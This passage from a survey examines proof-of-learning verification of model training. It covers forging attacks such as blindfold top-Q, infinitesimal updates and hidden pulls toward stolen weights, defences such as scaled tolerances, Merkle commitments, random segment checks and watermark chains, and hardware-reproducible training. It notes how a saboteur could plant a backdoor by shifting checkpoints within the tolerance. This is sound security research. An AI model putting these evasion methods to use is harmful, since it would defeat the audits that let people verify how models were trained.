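The other attack by Fang and colleagues exploits the rule that the verifier replays only the Q largest updates of each epoch. Jia and colleagues had already noted that a thief might produce some large genuine updates to attract the checks, but they did not test this. Fang and colleagues built the attack and named it *blindfold top-Q*. The thief places one checkpoint per epoch on the line from the random start to the stolen weights. From each checkpoint, the thief trains for Q · k real steps with a large learning rate, which gives Q large, valid updates. The rest of the epoch consists of interpolated moves to the next point on the line, each smaller than any of the valid updates.

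With Q = 5, the verifier always picked the five genuine updates and accepted the proof. A verifier who checked a sixth update would have found it invalid, so the thief has to know Q or overestimate it.

In this attack, the thief does real training only for the Q · k steps per epoch that the verifier replays. With k = 12 and Q = 1, both run 2,400 of the 78,000 steps, or 3.1%. Under this rule, the fewer steps the verifier replays, the less the thief has to train.

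Checking randomly chosen updates would quickly expose this forgery, since nearly all of its updates are false, but not the infinitesimal attack, which passes even when the verifier checks every update. A replay scheme therefore needs both a better way of choosing segments and a better tolerance.

### A tolerance that shrinks with the update

Fang and colleagues tested a repair for the tolerance. Let g be the update recorded in the log and g′ the update the verifier gets by replaying the same segment. The fixed rule accepts when the difference between them is below δ. The new rule accepts when

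‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖g‖ is the l2 length of the update and α is a constant. Tiny updates then get a tiny tolerance. In the infinitesimal attack, the recorded update might have length 0.0013 and the replayed one almost zero, so the allowed difference is almost zero, the actual difference is 0.0013, and the verifier rejects.

The rule also limits how much the two updates can differ in direction. Fang and colleagues prove that for any angle there is an α that keeps the updates within that angle of each other. They argue that hardware noise shouldn't change an update's direction much, or training would not converge. They used α = 1, which by geometry means that the two updates must be less than 60 degrees apart and neither can be more than twice as long as the other.

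With this rule, the infinitesimal attack and Attack II both failed, with errors above the tolerance throughout. An honest model trained with a learning rate a hundred times smaller than usual passed in all five runs, so the rule doesn't reject updates just for being small. Fang and colleagues write that the rule stops all known attacks. For the blindfold top-Q attack, this can be true only if the verifier also replays the filler updates, because the updates that the old selection rule picks are genuine and pass under any sensible tolerance.

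Fang and colleagues do not prove that the repair is secure, but they do show that a best tolerance exists for every step. There is a lower limit, below which the verifier accepts too few honest steps, and an upper limit, above which it accepts too many forged ones. If the upper limit is below the lower one, no tolerance can meet both requirements. Calculating either limit requires the exact distribution of the noise, which depends on the chip and the software, and nobody has a good model of it. The paper also leaves open whether a thief could adapt to the scaled rule. A thief who optimized the data would only need a direction within 60 degrees of the target, rather than the exact target as in Attack I, since the declared learning rate can supply the length. This is still hard with hundreds of thousands of weights, and the paper does not test it.

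### Does knowing the final weights make a valid proof cheaper?

All the successful attacks so far produce invalid proofs that pass an imperfect check, so a better check could in principle catch them. But a thief might instead find a *valid* proof, in which each segment really follows from the one before and the last checkpoint is the stolen model. Even a verifier who replayed every step with perfect precision would accept it. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) observes that such a proof would also leave two incompatible accounts of which examples the model had learned from, as in data forging.

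Security against this rests on what Fang and colleagues call the *cheapness* assumption, that any method of producing a valid proof from the dataset and the final weights takes, on average, at least as much computation as honest training. The assumption isn't obviously true, because the thief knows the final weights in advance and the owner didn't. For simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, everyone who trains long enough ends at the same weights, so a thief can get a valid proof just by training. Deep networks have many low points and many routes to each of them. It is an open problem in learning theory whether knowing one low point reduces the computation needed to find a valid route to it, and Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove the protocol secure until someone solves it.

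Fang and colleagues do prove that a low-cost method would have to produce unusual proofs. Suppose the cost of honest runs has a standard deviation of 5% of the average, and a thief's proofs always cost half the average. That is ten standard deviations below the average, so by Chebyshev's inequality honest training would produce proofs with costs that low at most 1% of the time. The thief's proofs would then come from a small group that a verifier might learn to recognize. Someone who trained honestly again and again, hoping for such a low-cost run, would need at least 109 runs for a two-in-three chance of getting one. But the argument treats cost as a property of the finished proof, so it doesn't cover a thief who has a shortcut for computing a proof of ordinary length and appearance.

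In their experiments, Fang and colleagues first repeated the measurement behind the reference distance, using many independent training runs. The final weights were on average 71.5 apart in l2 distance for ResNet-20 and 58.1 for ResNet-50, which is more than the length of the weight vectors (55.5 and 44.6). These distances imply that the weight vectors of two independently trained models point about 80 degrees apart, so they are nearly unrelated. A thief who trains normally will therefore not arrive at the stolen weights by accident. This result doesn't rule out a thief steering training toward those weights, so they tried several ways of doing that.

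Researchers tested whether a proof could be faked by reordering the real training data. They started from random weights, and again from a model trained for 200 epochs on labels from the stolen model. From each start, they took one training step on each example in the dataset separately. No single example moved the weights closer to the stolen model's. They inferred that no batch would either, because a batch's update is the average of its examples' updates. But an average can move closer to the target even when each update alone moves further away. For example, one update might go slightly towards the target and far to the left, while another goes slightly towards it and equally far to the right. Averaging them cancels the sideways movement and leaves only the movement towards the target. The experiment therefore makes reordering look unpromising but doesn't rule it out.

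They also tried to create suitable data by alternating between training the model normally on synthetic data and changing the data to bring the weights closer to W_T. When the training loss fell, the distance to W_T often rose, and vice versa. In a third experiment, they let the thief use a custom optimizer, which the protocol forbids. After every few honest steps, it combined the recent updates in whatever proportions brought the weights closest to W_T. The distance fell steadily but was still far from zero after 200 epochs, which took as much computation as honest training.

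Fang and colleagues believe that no method can currently produce a valid proof with little computation, though they say new optimizers might change that. Chang and colleagues base a formal security analysis on two similar assumptions. The first is that nobody can reach the stolen weights with less computation than the owner used, unless the training algorithm itself contains those weights. The second is that finding data for a chosen update takes more computation than computing an update. They support the second by noting that checking an answer usually takes less computation than finding one, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

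Their first assumption makes an exception for algorithms that contain the stolen weights, W_T. If the thief adds a term to the loss that pulls the model towards W_T, a strong enough pull gets it there in far fewer epochs than honest training. Jia and colleagues would reject such a loss as soon as they saw it. Chang and colleagues reply that provers may submit their training code as a finished program, and a verifier can't easily see what is inside it. Chang and colleagues' own defence judges a record by whether realistic data could have produced it, and this attack was the strongest against it in almost every setting they tried. The defence also picks the best of several competing records, so it needs an honest owner among the claimants.

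Reuel and colleagues cite the attacks of both Zhang and Fang when they list a proof-of-learning that withstands adversaries among the unsolved problems.

### When a coordinator sets the data and the learning rate

All of these forgers choose something that the verifier takes on trust, usually the data or the learning rate. Workers in outsourced training can't do this, because the coordinator gives them the starting weights, the batches in order, the learning rate and the code, and replays the training with its own copies. A cheating worker also has no stolen final weights to aim for, and only wants to be paid for steps it didn't run. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tested their attacks in this setting, so we can only infer which ones would survive from how they work.

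Attacks that alter the data fail because the coordinator replays with the original batches, and a hidden pull in the loss fails because the coordinator wrote the code. The infinitesimal attack mostly fails too, because the replay uses the real learning rate and moves the weights by a real update. But if the tolerance δ is too loose, a worker can still return unchanged weights whenever an honest update is smaller than δ. This is most likely late in training, when learning rates are low. It can also happen if the coordinator replays single steps and sets δ by the rule of thumb of averaging the size of a few gradient updates, since some honest updates will be smaller than that average.

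A simpler version of the blindfold attack still works. In each epoch, the worker trains honestly for one segment and fills the others with copies of the previous weights plus a trace of noise. The worker doesn't need a large learning rate, because the one genuine update is already the largest. If the coordinator replays only the largest update of each epoch, the proof will pass, even though at k = 12 the worker will have run only about 3% of the steps. The coordinator might still notice from the model's accuracy that it is badly undertrained. Selecting segments at random would expose the copies almost immediately, provided the worker can't predict the selection.

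The scaled tolerance stops workers who hand back unchanged weights, but at α = 1 it is too loose for this job. If the weights move steadily in one direction and a worker runs only 60 of a segment's 100 steps, the recorded update is 60% as long as the replayed one, and the difference between them is 40% of the replayed length. The coordinator accepts because the difference is smaller than the shorter update. Any worker who runs more than half of the steps passes, whether the steps go straight or wander at random. A worker using plain gradient descent would also pass by computing each gradient on half of the batch. This hardly matters against a thief, who would save little by doing half of the training, but a contractor paid for the full job could make a good profit by doing just over half of it.

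A smaller α lowers the share of steps a worker can skip. In the steady case, that share is at most α / (1 + α), or about 9% at α = 0.1. But the coordinator can set α that low only if honest noise stays below a tenth of every update, and Fang and colleagues report no measurements for such a setting.

A saboteur who wants to plant a backdoor can do all of the training but shift each checkpoint by slightly less than δ in a direction of their choice. With 780 segments and a tolerance of 0.008, the shifts could total about six reference distances if nothing counteracted them. Further training will undo some of that, but the fixed tolerance doesn't limit the total.

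A coordinator can use payment to deter shirkers, which an owner in a dispute with a thief can't do. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) presents a scheme for such paid workers, and mixes each worker's identity into the random seed so that one worker can't pass off another's proof as its own. The security of the replay still depends on how tight the tolerance is and whether the worker can predict which segments the coordinator will open.

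## What do commitments and random checks add to replay?

Most of the forgeries described so far depend on the order in which the two sides make their choices. A thief who already holds the checkpoints can pick data, a learning rate and starting weights that fit them. A worker who knows which segments the verifier will replay can train only those. Commitments force the prover to settle these choices early, and random checks let the verifier pick segments after the prover can no longer change anything.

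### What the prover commits to, and when

Publishing hashes is not enough on its own, because a thief can finish a whole forgery in private and then publish the hashes one at a time, at the pace of a real training run. The prover's commitments have to alternate with random numbers that the prover couldn't have known beforehand, roughly in this order:

1. The prover publishes a hash of the dataset, and publishes the training code and the settings, including the learning rate for every step.
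2. The verifier sends a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the batches.
3. The prover trains, and at the end of each epoch publishes one hash that covers all of that epoch's checkpoints.
4. After the last of these hashes, the verifier draws segments at random and replays them.

In this order, the thief described by Zhang and colleagues, who alters pictures until a batch fits an invented checkpoint, would have to publish the dataset before knowing which pictures will share a batch. Rearranging random starting weights to resemble the stolen ones also fails, because the verifier can regenerate the starting weights from the seed and compare them with the prover's. The verifier sees the learning rate before training begins and can refuse one that is absurdly small. Once the checkpoints are public, a prover who learns which segments the verifier has chosen to check can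 no longer repair those segments.

The drawback is that the prover has to interact with the verifier before training. A contractor or a regulated developer can do that, but the owner of a leaked model usually has not. None of the three redesigns discussed below takes all four steps.

### One hash for many checkpoints

Suppose an epoch has four segments. For each one the prover keeps a record with the checkpoint at its start, the list of batches and the weights at its end. Writing H for the hash function, the prover computes:

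h₁ = H(record 1), h₂ = H(record 2), h₃ = H(record 3), h₄ = H(record 4)

a = H(h₁, h₂), b = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(a, b)

The prover publishes only the root. If the verifier later draws segment 3, the prover sends record 3 together with h₄ and a. The verifier hashes the record to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get b, combines a with b, and checks that the result equals the published root.

If the prover has since replaced record 3 with a better forgery, h₃ changes, and so do b and the root. To get back to the old root, the prover would have to find a different h₄ or a that produces it, which means finding two inputs with the same hash. The two extra hashes take only 64 bytes, and the verifier never receives the other records.

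The prover must also be unable to influence the random draw. A verifier who is present can pick the numbers after receiving the root. Computing the draw from the root itself avoids this exchange, but it lets a forger keep changing an unimportant byte in a forged record and recomputing the root until the draw misses the forged segments. With 29 checks, a forger who skipped 10% of the run would need about 21 attempts. One who skipped half would need about 540 million, which is still only minutes of hashing on an ordinary graphics chip.

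### How many segments to check

Suppose the prover forged a share f of the segments and the verifier replays n of them, chosen at random. Each choice lands on a genuine segment with probability 1 − f, so the verifier finds at least one forgery with probability of about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of segments forged | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection | Chance of escaping 29 checks |
|---|---|---|
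| 50% | 5 | about 2 in a billion |
| 10% | 29 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 299 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 97% |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of segments forged, not the length of the run, so 29 checks give the same chance of catching a forgery in 780 segments as in a million. The formula allows the verifier to draw the same segment twice. Drawing without repeats does slightly better, and the difference matters in short runs. If one segment in a run of 1,000 is forged, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching it after checking 950 different segments.

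Replaying one random segment is enough to deter a worker who only wants to save money, provided that the worker loses the whole payment if the check fails and the payment is larger than the cost of the job. A worker who skips a share f of the job saves that share of the cost but loses the payment with probability f, so skipping any share lowers the worker's profit on average. This assumes that replay always detects a skipped segment and that the worker gains nothing else by cheating, so it doesn't cover a saboteur, who may need to tamper with only one segment.

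With random draws, the verifier also no longer needs every checkpoint, as it did when it ranked the updates by size. Random draws do little to keep a small dataset private, though, because 29 segments of 100 steps on CIFAR-10 still use nearly all of the images.

### Why one false jump can be enough

Jia and colleagues tested the joined log, in which a thief trains a fresh network briefly, jumps to the stolen weights and continues training from there. Only the jump is false, so if the log has 1,000 segments, 29 random checks miss it 97% of the time.

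The other 999 segments have to be genuine, but they can take less work than honest training if the protocol lets the prover declare the batch size. The thief can then fill the log with steps on one or two pictures each. Random checks therefore limit the share of the declared log that can be false, but they are little evidence of how much work went into it unless the verifier also fixes the number and size of the batches.

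Replaying the largest updates catches the jump but misses Fang and colleagues' blindfold forgery, in which all the false updates are small. Random checks would catch that forgery, so a verifier needs to replay both the largest updates and a random selection.

Against a verifier who uses both, the thief has to cut the jump into pieces shorter than the genuine updates that the verifier will pick. If each piece can cover a twentieth of the distance, the thief needs 20 false segments. In a log of 780 segments, 29 random checks find at least one of them 53% of the time, and 100 checks do so 93% of the time. A thief who can declare a large learning rate can make bigger genuine updates and therefore use bigger false pieces, which is another reason to fix the learning rates in advance.

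The combination also means the verifier must again receive every checkpoint to find the largest updates, or else trust the prover's report of their sizes.

### A test of the sampling formula

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme of this kind for scientists who check each other's training runs. The scientist first posts a *blueprint* with the dataset, architecture and settings of one planned run. During training, the scientist commits to each epoch's checkpoints by posting a single Merkle root to a shared public ledger. The verifier replays ten segments of 50 steps, chosen with randomness that becomes available only after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. The scientist can then delete the epoch's other checkpoints, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

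The verifier calculates the error by dividing the distance between the replayed and committed end weights by the distance between the start weights and the replayed end weights. A scientist who commits the same checkpoint as the start and end of a segment therefore gets an error of exactly 1, however small the updates are. To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a reference model under the same blueprint, replays segments of that run, and multiplies the largest error by ten.

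The verifier also trains a program on the reference run's gradient statistics to look for anomalies in the statistics that the scientist reports. This caught many kinds of tampering but not fabrication, in which the scientist stops training early and fills in the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics. Nguyen and colleagues tried three detectors. Given one fabricated and one honest run, the detectors ranked the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

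Replay did nearly all the work. In tests on three small networks with at most 500,000 weights, ten replayed segments exposed every run in which the scientist had flipped the signs of some gradients or corrupted some of the data, since both kinds of tampering affect every segment. For fabricated runs, the results roughly followed the formula:

| Share of the run skipped | Upper limit on escapes from the formula | Measured escapes, by network |
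|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31% to 49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | none |

The 49% comes from an image classifier whose runs had only 83 segments, where the exact chance of escape was 30%. Of its 45 fabricated runs, 22 passed. In 21 of these, the verifier had drawn no forged segment, which is unlucky but possible.

The remaining run is more informative, because the verifier drew a bad segment and accepted it. The scientist had computed only 35 of the segment's 50 steps, but the error was 0.58, within the tolerance of 0.65. Chips don't compute this kind of network in exactly the same way twice, and the tolerance for it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's reference run. Sampling helps only if replay can distinguish bad segments from good ones. At a tolerance of 0.65, a scientist who ran 70% of every segment could expect to pass no matter how many segments the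 verifier drew.

Replaying one submission's ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. One reference run can be used to verify many submissions under the same blueprint. Retraining the model alone could not verify a submission, because two honest runs end at different weights.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the verifier reveals the draws epoch by epoch and the total is fixed at ten, a scientist who has seen the tenth can safely fabricate the rest of the run, on average a little under a tenth of it. They propose selecting each segment independently with a small fixed probability, so that earlier draws reveal nothing about later ones. This weakens the protection only slightly. With 780 segments, 10% of them forged and 29 checks on average, the chance of missing the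 forgery rises from 4.7% to 5.2%.

The protocol also doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model. A thief could therefore commit to genuine segments from any small run and then submit the stolen weights, without needing a false jump. The verifier can fix this without replay by comparing the hash of each segment's end weights with the hash of the next segment's starting weights. The thief would then need one false segment again.

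The experiments provide little evidence about how the scheme would perform against a determined forger. In the fabricated runs, the committed weights were unchanged for every skipped segment, which is the easiest forgery to detect, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test logs designed to survive replay. They also drew the segments at the start of each run and did not implement the ledger. The blueprint fixes the data, which rules out doctored pictures, but the scientist still chooses the order of the batches.

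### Putting the commitment into the weights

Instead of using replay, *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) hides a chain of *watermarks* in the model as it trains. Each watermark is a string of 512 to 2,048 bits that someone with the right key can read from selected weights. If the model doesn't contain the watermark, only about 50% of the bits read will be correct, the same as guessing.

Training proceeds in stages that they call *shards*. At the start of shard x, the prover computes

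H(W_{x−1}, x, μ, id)

where W_{x−1} is the previous shard's final checkpoint, μ is a secret number from the verifier, and id identifies the prover. This hash determines the watermark, the key, and the positions of the weights that will carry the mark. The prover adds a term to the loss that pushes those weights towards the mark, and trains until at least 99% of the bits are right. After a last adjustment to the marked weights and some random noise on others, which makes it harder to reconstruct the training data, the checkpoint becomes W_x and the next shard begins.

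To check a shard, the verifier asks for W_{x−1} and W_x, recomputes the mark from W_{x−1} and compares it with the mark in W_x. The proof passes if at least 70% of the bits match and the model is accurate enough on a public test set. The verifier needs no training data.

The chain prevents a thief from working backwards, because the stolen weights already contain a mark derived from the owner's previous checkpoint, and the thief can't find a different checkpoint with the same hash. Straight-line forgeries also fail, because the invented checkpoints don't contain the right marks. To insert a new mark, a thief has to alter the stolen model, and the old mark may still be readable afterwards.

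Deng and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on seven kinds of network. Overwriting some weights took less than six minutes and left the owner's mark above 91%, but accuracy fell sharply, for example from 89% to 48% for one classifier on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the whole model on the original training data kept accuracy within a few points. It took 1.03 to 4.5 times as long as honest training, and the owner's mark fell to between 64% and 98%.

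In four of the 24 fine-tuning attacks, fewer than 70% of the bits in the owner's mark were correct afterward, so a verifier who applied the same limit would no longer recognize the owner. These four attacks were still not spoofs, because they took 1.7 to 2.7 times as long as honest training. The limit is also stricter than necessary, since even the weakest mark left after an attack, with 63.5% of its 512 bits correct, is about six standard deviations above chance.

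All this protects the owner's claim in the setting Deng and colleagues assume, a marketplace that refuses models without a registered watermark. They leave out buyers who don't check and attackers willing to spend more than the training cost. The watermarks are much weaker evidence that the prover did the training. The verifier learns that each checkpoint came after the previous one and that somebody embedded a watermark in it, but not which data the prover used or how many steps it ran.

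The verification procedure doesn't test the starting weights either. A prover could begin with an accurate public model that has no watermark, add marks for a few epochs, and present the result as a training run. The experiments don't cover this prover, who knows the verifier's secret number and has no earlier mark to erase. Dropping replay does make the known attacks on it irrelevant, as Deng and colleagues argue, but it also removes the only part of the check that tied the checkpoints to the data.

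The number of shards, which determines the prover's reward, is also a poor measure of work. In the paper's own tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.2 increased the number of shards per epoch from 0.36 to 0.78, while accuracy stayed around 90% to 92%. A prover could therefore more than double the claimed work without training for longer.

Checking the marks took 1.4% to 20% as long as training, according to the study's running times, though its summary gives a range of 1.5% to 10%. The comparison with older replay schemes is less favourable to the marks than it looks, because Deng and colleagues had the verifier replay almost the entire run, whereas replaying 29 random segments of 100 steps would cover only 3.7% of a 78,000-step run.

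### Judging a record by the data it implies

In many ownership disputes, nobody committed to anything before the theft, so the verifier can only compare competing records. Chang and colleagues designed their scheme for this case. They assume a stronger thief than the original protocol does, one who has the stolen model, the training data, the training program and the random seed, and lacks only the owner's intermediate checkpoints.

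They classify forgeries by whether the forger ran the declared program to produce the checkpoints or wrote the checkpoints first, and by whether the training data are real.

| | Real data | Invented or missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Forger runs the declared program | Hide a pull towards the stolen weights in the program | No advantage over using real data |
| Forger writes the checkpoints first | Declare a tiny learning rate, so that the data hardly matter | Place checkpoints on a straight line to the stolen weights, or train the stolen model backwards |

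To train backwards, the forger starts from the stolen model and trains it on wrongly labelled data while pulling its weights towards random starting values. The model gets steadily worse, and the forger reverses the list of checkpoints so that the model appears to improve. Chang and colleagues used this method to defeat an earlier scheme that checks only statistics of the checkpoints. When the owner had saved one checkpoint every five epochs, five of the scheme's six statistics were the same for the honest and forged records, and the sixth was better for the forged one.

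Their own test relies on the fact that the checkpoints in all these forgeries depend less on real training data than honest ones do. They express this with *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Under the two assumptions described earlier about the amount of computing required, they prove that the mutual information between real data and checkpoints is higher for an honest record than for one made with a manipulated program and less work. The hidden pull, for example, steers every update towards the same target whatever the data are.

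Nobody can measure mutual information directly for objects with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Instead, the verifier tries to recover the data from the checkpoints:

1. Start with a small set of artificial pictures and pick a stretch of the prover's record at random.
2. Load the checkpoint at its start, train on the artificial pictures with the prover's program, and compare the result with the recorded checkpoint at its end.
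3. Adjust the pictures to bring the two closer, and repeat with other stretches, 300 times in all.
4. Train three new networks on the finished pictures and measure their accuracy on real photographs.

The verifier awards the model to the party whose record gives the highest average accuracy. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' attack but serves the opposite purpose. The verifier adjusts the pictures, then tests whether a network learns anything about the real task from them.

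The experiments covered three networks and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with seven forged records for each combination. With the largest sets of artificial pictures (500 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100), the honest record always beat the forgeries, though sometimes narrowly, with accuracy between 1.07 and 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With only 10 or 100 pictures on CIFAR-10, at least one forgery beat the honest record in every combination that worked, so a verifier who used so few pictures to save computation would have credited the model to a forger. Chang and colleagues leave the trade-off between accuracy and computation to later work. They found larger margins on the harder dataset and take this as a promising sign for large models, but they did not test a language model.

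The proof does not fully support calling the test universal. The theorem is about mutual information, and its link to the accuracy of newly trained networks is an analogy with a noisy communication line, where a receiver can recover a message better if less of it was lost. The taxonomy also leaves out forged starting weights on the grounds that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test will detect them, although Zhang and colleagues had already forged weights that passed that test.

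An adaptive thief would also try to beat the new test itself, most obviously by weakening the hidden pull, which makes the record more like honest training but takes more epochs. Chang and colleagues tried two strengths of the pull, but did not search for one that would let the thief win the comparison with less work than honest training. The narrowest margin, 1.07 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, came from the hidden-pull attack.

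## Can training be repeated exactly, so that a disputed run can be settled?

Many forgeries against replay exploit the tolerance, δ, which verifiers need only because two honest runs end with slightly different weights. If honest runs matched bit for bit, the verifier could set δ to zero and compare 32-byte hashes instead of gigabytes of weights. Two parties who disagreed about a run could then find the first operation where their records differ, and a referee with very little computing power could settle the dispute by recomputing that one operation.

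### Why the same step gives different numbers on different machines

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits, and the chip rounds the result of every addition to fit, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and adding −100,000,000 then gives 0. If the chip adds 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 first, it gets 0, and adding 1 then gives 1.

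Sums in training are rarely this lopsided, so changing the order of addition usually changes only the last digits. But a single entry of a gradient can be the sum of millions of terms. The *kernel*, the program a chip runs for one operation such as a matrix multiplication, splits that sum among thousands of threads. Chips with different numbers of cores and amounts of fast memory split it differently. Even on one chip, if threads add to a shared total as soon as they finish, the order depends on timing.

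Large runs also spread each batch over many chips, which combine their partial sums over a network. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the communication software chooses the order of combination based on the message size, the number of chips and how they are connected. A run that restarts on a different number of chips therefore adds its gradients in a different order.

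*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several differences that have nothing to do with order. When computing a × b + c, some programs round once at the end and others also round after the multiplication. Apple's chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Random-number generators also differ between chips. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) gave five kinds of Nvidia chip the same seed and got identical random numbers only for requests of up to 40,960 values. *Hawkeye* (2026) adds that the matrix-multiplication units in Nvidia chips keep their intermediate sums in internal formats that depend on the chip's design.

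These tiny differences grow during training. Rhyner and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on an AMD chip and on an Nvidia chip, with each maker's ordinary software for 4-bit arithmetic. Both runs used the same starting weights and batches of educational web text. Their losses differed from the first step onward, by a median of 0.75% and a maximum of 13%.

The deterministic modes of training software solve only part of the problem. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that PyTorch, a widely used training library, guarantees determinism only within a single release on a single platform. It also reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the training software for its DeepSeek-V4 model deterministic from end to end. Donaghy and colleagues use the word *reproducible* only when different kinds of hardware produce the same bits.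 A verifier who doesn't own the prover's machines needs this stronger property.

### Recording which way the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let different chips produce slightly different results, then remove the differences before they spread. The trainer computes in 64 bits and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits, in both the forward and the backward pass. The differences appear in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding erases nearly all of them.

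Rounding fails for values that lie almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. Suppose for simplicity that the 32-bit numbers are the whole numbers. If the trainer's chip computes 6.5001 and the auditor's chip computes 6.4999, the trainer rounds to 7 and the auditor to 6. The trainer therefore logs "up" for this value, and the auditor follows the log and rounds to 7 instead.

An auditor who followed the log for every value would introduce new errors. If the trainer has 7.0001 and the auditor 6.9999, both round to 7 without the log, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would end up at 6. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when the value is further than some threshold from the nearest 32-bit number, and otherwise logs "ignore". Srivastava and colleagues choose the threshold for each type of layer by measuring how much results can differ between chips. For convolutions,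 which add up many products, it was about 0.3 of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. For normalization layers it was almost 0.5, so the trainer logs a direction only for values very close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers.

They tested this on three kinds of Nvidia chip, training ResNet-50 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, for one epoch on Shakespeare. The final weights were identical for every pairing of trainer and auditor. Rounding from 64 to 32 bits without the log did not produce identical weights.

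The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as in a run without rounding or logging, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The bigger problem is storage. Each log entry has only three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte. After compression, the log took 91 to 96 megabytes per training step for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 for GPT-2. Over the roughly 78,000 steps of the ResNet-50 run, this comes to more than 7 terabytes, about as much as saving the weights after every step.

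For GPT-2, Srivastava and colleagues report that the log takes less than a 140th of the storage that the checkpoints of Jia and colleagues would need if the trainer saved one, at 2.78 gigabytes, at every step. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the average would be 28 megabytes per step, not much more than the log. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, so nearly all of the log goes unused. The trainer still has to record the whole log because nobody can yet predict which corrections will be needed.

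The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the result. A trainer who knows what chip the auditor will use can work out which values will fall near a midpoint and choose whether each is rounded up or down. If a step has 25 such values, the trainer can choose among 2²⁵, or about 33 million, possible outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer can't use this to plant an arbitrary backdoor because every outcome still comes from the agreed data and settings. In their measurements, models trained on different chips ended 1.1 apart in l2 distance, compared with 133 for models trained on the data in a different order.

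The auditing procedure as written has a further gap. When the log differs from the auditor's own rounding, the auditor follows the log without checking that the value is near a midpoint. A trainer could therefore log false rounding directions for values far from any midpoint. The auditor could prevent this by rejecting such entries, and this check would be easy to add.

### Making every chip add in the same order

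*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) fixes the order of the additions instead, so the trainer has nothing to log. Its library, RepOps, contains versions of the common operations that add in the same order on every chip. The team works mostly at Gensyn, a company building a network for training models on strangers' machines.

Large matrices can be multiplied reproducibly with only a moderate slowdown. Each entry of the result is a separate sum, so the chip can compute many entries at once and in any order. Only the additions within each sum have to follow a fixed sequence. Large matrices have enough entries to keep all the threads busy, and above about 1,000 rows and columns the reproducible version took 30% to 60% longer than the ordinary one. For 256 by 256 matrices, it took about three times as long.

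Whole models show the same pattern. Training Llama-1B, a small language model from Meta, took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre chip, but 374% longer on the older and smaller T4. Training DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, took 258% longer on the T4 and 312% longer on the A100. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight Llama took 126% longer. All of these tests used 32-bit arithmetic on a single chip, which is very different from how developers train large models. Arun and colleagues explain that 16-bit arithmetic follows the common rounding standard less consistently across chips, and they left clusters of chips to later work.

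Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, have since extended RepOps to an entire pretraining run. Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words) using 48 Nvidia H100 chips. To make every step repeatable on a single machine, they fixed three more things:

1. The order of the training data, which in ordinary software depends on the number of chips. Here it depends only on the seed and the dataset.
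2. The order in which chips and machines combine their gradients.
3. The random numbers, which a formula computes from the seed and the position of each number, so the division of the work among threads doesn't matter.

They also trained with 8-bit whole numbers in most of the matrix multiplications. This ran about 1.8 times as fast as their reproducible 16-bit version on a single machine, but the final loss differed from that of an ordinary 16-bit run by about 0.2, on a loss of about 2.6.

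The run took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of computing. On the same six machines, ordinary PyTorch processed 1,136,000 tokens per second and the reproducible software processed 217,500, which is 5.2 times slower. Hashing the model's state after every step took about six seconds and reduced the speed further, to 169,400. The released run was therefore about 6.7 times slower than an ordinary one, which would have finished in about four days.

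Gensyn released the dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a program that replays any step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor. Based on the formats Donaghy and colleagues describe, a checkpoint with its optimizer state takes about 16 gigabytes, and all the checkpoints take about 13 terabytes. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 chips, so a single H100 should take about 20 minutes to replay one step and about three years to replay the whole run.

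Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to certify a few steps each. They write that the run ends in a single hash that proves the model was trained as declared. But a hash is only a commitment, so their claim holds only for the steps that somebody has replayed. The other steps could hide the few examples that a backdoor needs.

### Adding without any rounding

Fixing the order doesn't help when two makers' chips round intermediate results differently. Rhyner and colleagues say this is common in low-precision arithmetic, and their method removes the rounding. In the 4-bit format they use, 32 numbers share one scale, and each number can take only 15 values. All the products in a sum are then whole multiples of one small unit, and the chip adds them in a 32-bit register with 24 binary digits of precision. If the absolute values of the products add up to less than 2²⁴ units, no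 partial sum needs rounding, so every order gives the same result.

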